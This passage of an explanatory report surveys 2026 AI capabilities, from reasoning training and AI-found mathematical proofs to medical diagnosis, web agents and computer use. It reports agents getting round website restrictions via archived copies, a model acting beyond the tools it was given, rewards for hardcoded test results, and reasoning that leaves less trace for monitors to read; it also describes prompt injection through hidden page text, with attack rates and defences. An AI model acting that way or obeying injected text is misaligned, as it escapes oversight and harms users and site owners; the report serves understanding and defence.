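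Editing involves a trade-off between making the requested change and leaving everything else alone. On FiVE, a video editing benchmark, Yang and colleagues' model scored 72% for carrying out the requested edits, compared with 48% for the best of seven other systems. But their model also altered the structure of the original scene almost three times as much as Wan-Edit, which scored 47%. A system that changes very little will preserve the background well, so both measures are needed to judge an editing system.

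The better image generators have improved a great deal at rendering text. On LongText, which tests long passages of text in images, Yang and colleagues report scores of 97.5 in English and 96.8 in Chinese for their model. Alibaba's Qwen-Image scored above 94 in both languages, while a small version of the Flux generator scored 60.7 in English and 0.5 in Chinese. Progress on text in video is less certain. Google's developer guide promises correct, readable text in videos from version 1.1, three months after the model card listed text as a weakness. The guide gives no measurement.

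### Agents and video generators

The models that are best at reasoning and acting output only text, so they do not generate video themselves. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* product page presents Gemini as the model for building agents and Omni as a separate product. Omni can return text alongside its videos, but according to the developer guide it doesn't accept system instructions (the standing orders developers give an agent) and can't reason across several videos.

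An agent can still use a video generator as a tool. If the user with the sales report wanted a 30-second video summary, the agent could write the prompts, have the harness request a ten-second clip and two extensions, and inspect frames from the result. The video would cost about $3 at ten cents a second. The agent should add the competitors' prices afterwards with an ordinary editing program, because a generator might draw $45 as $46.

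## Reasoning: what models can work out and how

The leading models output only text and do much of their thinking in text. Suppose a user asks for the smallest whole number that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7, 2 when divided by 5 and 1 when divided by 3. The reasoning trace might list numbers that meet the first condition: 4, 11, 18, 25, 32. Of these, only 32 leaves 2 when divided by 5, but it leaves 2 instead of the required 1 when divided by 3. Adding 35 keeps the first two remainders and gives 67, which meets all three conditions.

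### Why written steps help

A network does a fixed amount of work for each token. The data pass through perhaps a hundred layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so a problem with too many dependent steps can't be solved in one pass. But once the model has written down an intermediate result, such as that 32 fails, the next pass can start from it. A trace of ten thousand tokens chains ten thousand passes and includes the failed attempts.

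The model generates its reasoning trace by prediction, like any other text. The trace is not a log of the network's calculations, some of which may never appear in it.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Earlier models could write out steps in the style of the worked solutions in their training data, but they seldom caught their own mistakes. Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks improved this a great deal. In one widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, an attempt's score *r* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training software compares it with the scores of the other attempts at the same problem to compute an advantage:

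*A* = (*r* − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

The sign of *A* determines whether training raises or lowers the probability of the attempt's tokens, and its size determines by how much. In the earlier example, four of sixteen attempts to repair a program passed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would be 3.87, so rare successes have a stronger effect. If all sixteen pass or all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and must find harder ones as it improves.

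A model can learn to reason without worked solutions to imitate. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek described a model it had trained this way, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was rewarded only for correct answers and a fixed format. During training, its score on the AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning traces also grew longer, and it began to go back and recheck its work, presumably because attempts that did so were right more often.

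The method can only be as good as the checker. A program with the expected test results written into it earns the same score as one that works, and a lucky guess earns the same score as a sound argument. Mathematicians can avoid rewarding lucky guesses by using proof languages such as Lean and Isabelle, in which a computer verifies every logical step.

### More computation for each answer

A user can also have a trained model reason more by letting it write a longer trace or attempt the same question several times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. When *p* is 5%, that chance is 64% with twenty attempts and 99.4% with a hundred.

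Extra attempts help only if the system can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. A proof checker does this almost perfectly. If a checker instead accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones, and 5% of the model's attempts are right, then about 84% of the accepted answers are right. A thousand more attempts would not raise that share. Without a checker, the system can choose the most common answer. But if the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, extra attempts make the system more likely to choose that wrong answer.

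More computation also helps little when the model lacks a fact or has misperceived a picture, as Kelly and colleagues found with Gemini 4 Carbon.

### Answers without a trace

Researchers can measure how much the written steps (the chain of thought, or CoT) contribute by forbidding them. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) did this on 43 benchmarks from different fields. GPT-5.5 was right half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. This length is called the model's 50% time horizon, and for frontier models it has doubled roughly every year since 2019. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

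In September the researchers ran 37 of the benchmarks on a newer model and published the results as *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. The table gives the share of correct answers on some of these benchmarks.

| Task, answered without a trace | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract grid puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
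| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen, number puzzles | 3% | 15% |

GPT-6 Astra could follow a chain of ten lookups, each depending on the last, without error. It is still weak at puzzles such as sudoku, where people usually try a number and erase it if it leads to a contradiction.

The new model's time horizon is hard to estimate because it scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks and the suite has few long tasks on which it could fail. A curve fitted to the short-answer results gave a horizon of 2.5 hours but no meaningful upper limit. When the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that the model would score zero on all of them, the estimate fell to about 19 minutes. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. According to the post, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes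 on mathematics alone.

One commenter objected that the imaginary zeros assume the answer, since the model might well succeed on half of real tasks that take two to four hours. The objection is fair, and the researchers agree they need longer tasks. Their estimate of the 80% horizon depends much less on the assumption. It is one minute without the imaginary benchmarks and a minute and a half with them. Silent reasoning has improved faster than the researchers expected. Their earlier median forecast was that the 50% horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028. They consider the improvement a safety concern because developers read traces to catch a model planning something harmful, and they have less to read when a model doesn't need a trace.

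Part of the benefit of a reasoning trace comes from the extra computation, regardless of which words it contains. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question raised GPT-6 Astra's score on competition mathematics by 12.4 points. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but the network can use the computation it does on each one to work on the answer. Extending the list to 1,000 brought no further gain, and adding ten numbers lowered the score on one test of strategic reasoning by 14 points. Unlike a real trace, the numbers don't let the model write down an intermediate result and build on it.

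### The unit distance problem

The mathematical results of 2026 required far longer arguments than any of these questions did. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2*n* pairs, because each point has four neighbours and each pair uses two points. A finer grid with five spacings to the unit gives about 6*n*, because each point has four partners along the grid lines and, by Pythagoras, eight more at offsets of three and four spacings. The best such grids reach *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs for some constant *C*. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

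On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the proof constructs arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs, where *δ* is a fixed number above zero. The grids come from the arithmetic of the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are integers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems, whose richer symmetries produce more unit distances, and used tools from algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist. Specialists knew these tools well but were surprised that they applied to a question about points in a plane.

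OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose and says it solved the problem autonomously, although people chose a collection of Erdős problems for it to attempt. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. Outside mathematicians also checked it and wrote a companion paper explaining the argument and its background. The model had given no value for *δ*, and Will Sawin of Princeton showed that 0.014 works. This exponent is small (*n*^0.014 reaches 10 only when *n* has 72 digits), but any fixed value above zero refutes the conjecture. The best known upper bound still grows as *n*^(4/3), so the true rate remains open.

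The Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80-year-old Erdős problem* attributes the success to the model working on the assumption that Erdős was wrong and applying known approaches until it found a counterexample. Few people had a reason to do the same. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman says that AI systems can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians. A long search with no early sign of success could take up a year of a person's career, whereas a company pays only for the computation.

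### The Jacobian conjecture

The second result is much easier to check. It concerns polynomial maps, which take a point and compute each coordinate of a new point by adding and multiplying the old coordinates. For example, the polynomial map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) is invertible, because subtracting *y*² from the first coordinate recovers the original point.

The Jacobian determinant of a map is a number computed from its derivatives at each point. Where it isn't zero, the map is locally invertible, meaning that it sends different points to different places if they are close enough together. The Jacobian conjecture says that if the determinant of a polynomial map is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is invertible and its inverse is also polynomial. This is easy to prove in one dimension, since a polynomial with a constant derivative is a straight line.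 In two dimensions it is still open.

In three dimensions the conjecture is false. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog What's new, gives the map in full. In the letters *x*, *y* and *z*, its three coordinates are:

*F*₁ = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*F*₂ = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*F*₃ = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

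The map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this by hand. For the second point, *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2. Then *F*₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, *F*₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 and *F*₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The remaining step, checking that the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, is slow by hand but quick with algebra software.

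The map was hard to find because almost everything in its Jacobian determinant has to cancel. The map has degree seven, so the determinant could have degree up to 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all but the constant one must be zero, which gives 1,329 conditions. (Tao gives 1,299, apparently a slip.) Three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 adjustable coefficients in total. Tao concludes that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

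Mathematicians worked out afterwards why the cancellation happens. Multiplying a linear expression such as *s* − ½*t* by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear expression, so three different linear-quadratic pairs give the same cubic. If the linear expression is not also a factor of the quadratic one, the three factors stay far enough apart after a small change in the pair to tell which is which. The operation is therefore invertible locally but not globally.

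The counterexample is this multiplication, restricted to certain cubics and rewritten in three coordinates. Tao's formulas show that the three points above correspond to the three ways of splitting *s*²*t* − ¼*t*³, which equals *t*(*s* − ½*t*)(*s* + ½*t*). Surprisingly, the restricted pairs form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify this by calculation but has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it. He used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations.

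Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture using Claude Fable 5 and announced it in a casual post on X, according to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map in Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map. People therefore chose the target and supplied the later explanation.

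### Yang–Mills theory and exotic spheres

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without such a proof. The result settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, as Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. The other half, a proof that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts, including Douglas and Gross, accepted the proof but wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

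According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in papers dated 4 December. The conjecture says that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that match it continuously but not smoothly, and the main result has a Lean proof. The idea of an exotic sphere came from the mathematician John Milnor, who found the first ones, in seven dimensions, in 1956.

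### Outside mathematics and programming

Progress may not have been as fast in other fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to four measures of ability and found that progress had sped up on three: a general index of capabilities, time horizons and a mathematics index. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and have since improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Epoch AI found no acceleration on this measure, but had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

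All three accelerating measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers, so Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. The cause of the speed-up is also uncertain, because longer reasoning traces, heavier reinforcement learning and more computation at answer time all arrived within a few months of each other.

Medical diagnosis requires a different kind of reasoning, because a doctor must decide what to find out next and when to stop. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its MAI-DxO system. Reuters' *Microsoft Develops AI Tool That Can Diagnose 'Sequentially' Like A Doctor* (2026) describes it as a simulated panel of clinical experts that chooses which questions to ask and which examinations and tests to order. Both the system and the physicians in the study worked on simulated cases.

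박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the hardest cases it was tested on. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% when they could use textbooks and search the internet, and 22% when they could not. On more typical cases from emergency admissions at US hospitals, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

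The physicians were primary care doctors and general internists working alone. The study did not test the specialists or teams who would normally handle cases as difficult as the journal's in a hospital. An earlier version, from 2025, was even less fair. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, its 21 generalists had no textbooks, search engines or colleagues, and scored 19.9% against the system's 85%. The new results show that the system is better at rare diseases than a lone generalist with a search engine, but not that it is better than the doctors who would see such patients.

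The simulation is also simpler than real practice. The answers in a case file are clear, whereas a patient may forget a symptom or play it down. A doctor can also notice how a patient walks or breathes. Every patient in the journal's series has an illness unusual or instructive enough to publish, so the cases can't show how often the system would suspect a rare disease in someone with a common one. The journal also publishes the diagnoses, which may have been in the models' training data. For these reasons, the emergency cases are probably a better guide to ordinary practice, and the physicians came closer on them.

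Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that much of the improvement came from the underlying models. Microsoft tried the system with models from several companies and got the best results with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The simulated panel improved the results further. So at least some of the progress in general-purpose models has carried over to medicine, although these cases have known answers, as mathematics tests do.

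In a separate study, also published in *Science*, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI reasoning model on real emergency cases, at three moments between a patient's arrival and admission. NPR's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) reports that the model outperformed two experienced physicians overall. Rodman, one of the researchers, told NPR that it would probably have done worse with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

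Neither study measured whether patients recover sooner or suffer fewer mistakes when doctors use such a system. Microsoft has arranged a study with Beth Israel Deaconess that will follow real patients in the emergency department and on the wards.

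## Searching the web and calling software tools

A model has to get a recent exchange rate or a competitor's current price from other software, because it can't work out either one by reasoning alone.

### Inside a tool call

Suppose one of the competitors in the sales report lists its price as £35, and the report needs dollars. The developer has given the model a tool for this. Its description consists of a name, a sentence saying that the tool returns the rate between two currencies on a given day, and a schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts and their types. With this description in its context window, the model writes a request:

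`{"tool": "get_exchange_rate", "from": "GBP", "to": "USD", "date": "2026-11-29"}`

The exact format of a tool call varies between companies. Some harnesses enforce the format by setting the probability of any token that would break it to zero. This prevents syntax errors such as a missing bracket, but the call can still contain incorrect values, such as a wrong date.

The harness checks the request against the schema and runs an ordinary program. The program finds no rate because 29 November 2026 was a Sunday, so the harness returns a line of text with that result and the date of the latest rate, the 27th. If the harness had returned only an error number, the model might have sent the same request again. Instead, the model repeats the request with the new date and receives, say, 1.30, which makes the price $45.50. The model then decides whether to move on or check if the British price includes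 sales tax.

Capable models rarely get the format of a tool request wrong. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined the 4,666 steps that a small open model, MiroThinker-30B, took on 100 hard search questions. Only 22 requests were unreadable, and 109 named a tool that didn't exist. In 434 steps the model used a tool for the wrong purpose, such as giving a web address to a search engine instead of opening the page, and in 392 a website blocked the model.

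Such errors are often harmless, because the agent receives the error and tries something else. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 72% of the model's steps had such errors, yet it answered 63% of the questions correctly. On the hard search questions, 25% of its steps had them, and it answered 17% correctly.

### Shared protocols and running code

If every application needed its own connection to every service, ten applications and twenty services would require 200 connectors. With a shared standard they need thirty, one for each application and one for each service. The most widely used standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic published it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. The owner of a service, such as a calendar or a customer database, runs a small program called an MCP server. The harness gets a list of tools from the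 server, with each tool's name, description and schema. It can then pass on the model's requests without software written specially for that service.

Connecting many services can use a lot of tokens. Five hundred tools with 200-token descriptions would take up 100,000 tokens before the user had asked anything, so some harnesses let the model search for a tool and load only the descriptions it needs.

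A model that can write and run programs needs fewer specialised tools. With a tool that opens one page at a time, comparing prices on 300 product pages takes 300 calls. The model could instead write one program that opens all the pages, extracts the prices and prints a short table.

In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, the software developer Willison (2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5 a screenshot of an unwanted scrollbar, asking it to find the cause, and leaving his computer. When he returned, it had opened a browser and navigated to the faulty dialog, though he had given it no tool for controlling a browser. It was using the command line to open a test page in Safari and running a Python program to find the right window on the screen. This flexibility also makes code hard to restrict, because a developer who permits arbitrary programs can't easily list everything they might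 do.

### Why whole web pages fill the context window

A web page contains far more than its visible text. The agent may receive the page's code or its accessibility tree, a structured list of its buttons, links and fields. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (Gaur and Lane, 2026) reports that single pages in WorkArena, a benchmark built on business software, run from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens. Two of the largest would fill a context window of a million tokens. At Anthropic's prices for Fable 5.2, reading one of these would cost $4, and keeping it in the record would add ten cents to each later step.

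Most of the web page content an agent receives is irrelevant to its next action. In Gaur and Lane's example, an agent needs to know only that an email field is empty, but it also receives tens of thousands of tokens of menus, footers and advertising. They argue that the extra text also makes the model reason worse, so it may repeat actions or lose track of its goal. They propose a separate model call that reads the page and returns only the relevant elements. This call runs again only when the address changes, a new menu appears or an action fails.

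They offer this as an untested design sketch, and the findings they review are more mixed than their argument suggests. One study found that stronger models work better with a page's raw code than with a compact version. Another found that agents got stuck even with only about 7,000 tokens in the context window, so excess text can't be the only cause. Filtering can also remove information the model needs, such as a delivery charge.

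### Following a research question

Suppose the user now asks when the competitor raised its price from $40 to $45. A search tool usually returns about ten results, each with a title, an address and a two-line extract. The model first searches for the company's name with "price increase" and gets mostly news about the company's shares. It then searches with the product's name and finds a press release dated 3 March and a dealer's page that gives the date as 1 April.

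The agent has to open both pages, because the extracts don't explain the difference. The press release announces a change that takes effect in April, so both dates are correct and the answer is 1 April. If the conflict were real, the agent would have to weigh the sources, and five news articles that copied the same press release would count as one source. The agent should cite the page that contains the date. It can reasonably stop when two independent sources agree and further searches add nothing.

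Models fail at different points in this process. Yu and colleagues gave MiroThinker-30B and GPT-5-mini only a search tool and a tool for opening pages, then used GPT-5 to classify their failures. On BrowseComp, the set of 100 hard questions mentioned above, the most common failure for both models was writing poor queries (47 cases for MiroThinker and 41 for GPT-5-mini). GPT-5-mini also stopped too early in 20 cases and relied on extracts without opening the page in another 20. On XBench-DS, a second set of 100 questions, GPT-5-mini stopped too early 75 times and MiroThinker once.

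The researchers report that models with fewer such faults answered more questions correctly. In seven of the eight comparisons, the share of faultless attempts was within five percentage points of the share of correct answers. But a judge that looks for a fault in every failed attempt will nearly always find one, so this match is less informative than it seems. Both models are also far weaker than today's best.

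### Scores on hard searches

BrowseComp questions have short answers that are easy to check but hard to find. A typical question gives several vague clues about a person or document and asks for the name. OpenAI, which published the test in April 2025, asked people to try the questions without AI and let them give up after two hours. They gave up on 71% of the questions, and about 86% of the answers they gave were right, so they solved roughly a quarter of what they attempted.

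The best models are now far above that. R&D World (2026) lists June BrowseComp scores of 84.4% for GPT-5.5 and 88.0% for Claude Mythos 5, with Mythos 5 reaching 93.3% when several agents shared the work. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 90.8% in agentic search for the later Claude Opus 5, presumably on the same test. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra the state of the art in browsing. BrowseComp is probably close to its ceiling. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists two other tests under search and omits BrowseComp.

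One of the two is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. Tools raised GPT-5.5's score on it from 41.4% to 52.2% and Mythos 5's from 59.0% to 64.5%, according to R&D World. The stronger model gained less, perhaps because it could already recall more of what a search would find. Another problem with testing agents on published questions is that the answers may be online too. Anthropic blocked some websites for this exam and lists them in its system card.

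The comparison with people is valid but covers only a narrow kind of task. An agent can open hundreds of pages, which most people would get too bored to do. Each question also has a single answer that the agent can recognise when it finds it, which is seldom true of questions such as whether a competitor's pricing is sustainable.

### Citations in long reports

The second test in Anthropic's list, DRACO, grades long research reports. Its 100 tasks came from users of the search company Perplexity and cover ten fields, including medicine and law. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the best system in the original study scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy, the two weakest areas. It also quotes results from DeepResearch Bench, which checks whether the cited page supports the claim. Accuracy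 on that test ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. At those rates, about four to thirteen of the citations in a report with 60 would not support the text.

The DeepResearch Bench figures are for systems from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Neither test appears to have a human baseline, so it is unclear how a careful researcher with the same deadline would score.

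Checking a citation means confirming that the address exists, that the page supports the claim, and that the page is reliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of research systems, finds no benchmark that covers every step from the claim to the reliability of the source. A report could therefore get full marks for accurately citing a page that is wrong.

Mistakes can also arise before the writing begins, for example when a subagent misstates a source in its summary and the lead model repeats it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a way to find these mistakes. The researchers sample up to ten sentences per agent from each research task, discard those that need no citation, and check the rest against what that agent had received.

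Yu and colleagues looked for other faults in long reports by running two open-source systems on 100 tasks each. The first, using GPT-5, drifted from the user's instructions in 51 reports and included unsupported statements in 25. The second, using the smaller Step-3.5-Flash, drifted in 7 reports, included unsupported statements in 80, and ignored contradictions or favoured one source in 23. Because the systems used different models, the results don't show whether the model or the harness caused the differences.

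### Live websites

Besides reading web pages, people fill in forms, apply filters and put things in baskets, on sites that change from week to week. Early tests used saved copies of pages or a few cooperative sites, and agents did well on them. In 2025, the Online-Mind2Web benchmark tested agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites. According to Gaur and Lane's summary, agents were up to 59% less competent than static benchmarks had suggested. Part of the gap came from changing content, such as a cookie banner covering the button the agent needs to click, and part from flaws in how the earlier tests measured success.

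Models have since come close to mastering short tasks on a single site. In *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) therefore built 200 longer tasks that span several live sites. They asked 248 people in the US and UK to label tasks in their browsing histories, then combined related tasks into longer ones. A typical task is to find ten knee surgeons in New York, keep each one's profile open in a tab, and list them in a spreadsheet. Each task has about six requirements, and an agent succeeds only if it meets all of them within 100 steps. A model grades the attempts and agreed with human graders on 93% of a sample of tasks.

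| Share of tasks fully completed | Easy (45) | Medium (46) | Hard (109) | All (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8% | 71.7% | 11.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 3.7% | 33.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% | 1.8% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.1% | 17.4% | 4.6% | 13.5% |

The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Opus 4.6 completed 85% of the easy and medium tasks, but more than half of the set is hard. GPT-5.4 wrote 80 of the hard tasks from human examples. The step limit also affects the figure. Opus 4.6 reached it on 39% of tasks, often while still gathering information for a document it had not begun, and it completed many more tasks when Jang and colleagues allowed 200 steps. GPT-5.4 sometimes wrote a sound plan but stopped without carrying it out. Both models scored zero on tasks with many parallel parts, such as planning a trip to all thirty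 major-league baseball stadiums.

The agents could also work around obstacles. When a product page failed to display, GPT-5.4 opened its source code and read the stock and sizes there. Opus 4.6 sometimes fetched an old copy of a page from the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, when a site refused access. This completes the task, but it can also bypass a restriction the site's owner intended.

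These results are from April 2026, and both companies have replaced the models several times since. In a newer test on live sites, *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench*, from the web agent software company Browser Use, reports that Fable 5 scored 80.0% on the company's own 100 tasks, 12 points ahead of GPT-5.5, at a cost of $580.87. Agents are also getting faster. An agent with Opus 4.6 took about half an hour for 100 steps, longer than most people would wait for a shopping comparison. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, with an improved harness, completes tasks on the Mind2Web benchmark 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

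### Waiting and monitoring

Some tasks require an agent to wait for an event it can't hasten, such as concert tickets going on sale. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, where messages arrive and prices change according to a script. One task is to watch a jobs page and apply for any new position that mentions Kubernetes, a program for managing servers. In 20 of the tasks, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it keeps watching for the full ten minutes.

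The researchers compared two waiting tools. With the first, the agent sleeps for a fixed time, then checks the page again. With the second, the agent specifies a condition, and the harness watches the page and wakes the agent when the content changes. Three models with these tools completed between 46% and 75% of the tasks.

The choice of tool mattered more as the wait grew longer, because each time a sleeping agent wakes, the model has to reprocess its growing record. On tasks stretched to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 56% at a cost of $4.65 with the first tool and 69% at a cost of $0.48 with the second.

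The lower scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that never reports anything would pass the 20 tasks in which no event occurs. An agent that always reported success after nine and a half minutes would pass nearly all of the 38 tasks that only require watching, though it would react very slowly. GPT-5.4 was the newest model in the test and ran with little reasoning, so the scores are better evidence about the tools than about what the best models can do.

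### Instructions hidden in web pages

The model reads everything as one sequence of tokens, including the user's request and the text of any page the agent opens. A competitor's page could contain white text on a white background telling AI assistants to describe its product as the cheapest. A person wouldn't see it, but the model might follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In Fortune (2025), George Chalhoub of University College London explains that it "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". An agent with access to the user's email could do more harm than a false price comparison, such as sending private messages to a stranger.

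Browsing agents are especially exposed to malicious instructions. Anthropic points out that any page, advertisement or script can contain one, and that an agent able to fill in forms and download files gives an attacker many ways to do harm. Users may not notice an attack, since the final answer can look normal and few people read hundreds of logged steps.

The risk from attacks depends on the setting and on how many times the attacker can try. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated software through a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

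Later models resist prompt injection much better. According to The Decoder, no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent worked in 129 test scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system card describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external test of this kind. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of about 0.05% for attacks typed into the chat, but 3.77% for instructions hidden in material that an agent processes.

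The companies test with different attacks, so their figures don't show whose model is safer. A model that resists attack in all 129 test scenarios could still have a true attack success rate of about 2%. The rates apply only when there is an attack. Most web pages don't contain one, but an attacker who plants text on a popular page can reach thousands of agents. OpenAI said in December 2025 that this problem, known as prompt injection, may never be fully solved.

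Developers therefore combine several defences. They train models to ignore instructions in outside text, and they run classifiers, separate models that scan incoming text for attacks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft also marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. Filtering pages before the model reads them can also help. Gaur and Lane cite FocusAgent, a system that cut page text by more than half and lowered the success rate of injections.

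These defences can make an agent substantially less useful, though figures are hard to find. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless page in 200, an agent that read 100 pages would have about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. Asking the user to approve every purchase or message stops many attacks, but the user then has to stay nearby. The safest arrangement is to deny an agent that reads the open web any access to private data or email, but then it can't send anyone the sales report it writes.

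## Operating a computer through its screen

Suppose the user's company now wants its own new prices in its ordering program, which is fifteen years old and has no MCP server, web page or import function. The leading models can enter the prices as a person would, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Operating ordinary software this way is called computer use.

### From screenshot to click

The harness takes a screenshot and passes it to the model with the user's request. The model works out the next step in its reasoning trace and writes a tool call such as "click at 1412, 655", where the numbers are the distances in pixels from the left and top edges of the screen. The harness moves the pointer, clicks, waits for the program to respond, and takes a new screenshot. Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*, a guide from a company that runs browsers for agents, lists clicking,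 typing, pressing keys and scrolling among the actions that OpenAI's model can request. The cycle repeats until the model judges the job finished or needs the user. OpenAI designed its first agent of this kind, from January 2025, to ask for confirmation before sensitive steps such as entering login details.

Finding the right pixel is hard because controls can be very small. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, a tick box 16 pixels wide takes up about 1/8,000 of the image. If the harness halves the screenshot's width and height to save tokens, the box shrinks to 8 pixels wide, and a click five pixels to the left or right of its centre misses it. Huxiu's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra，称其具备AGI级能力并开启新时代* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate controls on screens from professional software.

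At that rate, an agent would make thirty clicks without a miss only about 10% of the time. Agents complete thirty-click tasks far more often than that, partly because most buttons are easier to hit than those in the test, and partly because the next screenshot usually reveals a miss. If a tick box is still empty, the agent can click again. A click on the wrong row of a payroll table is more dangerous, because the screen looks normal afterwards.

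### Screen, page structure or code

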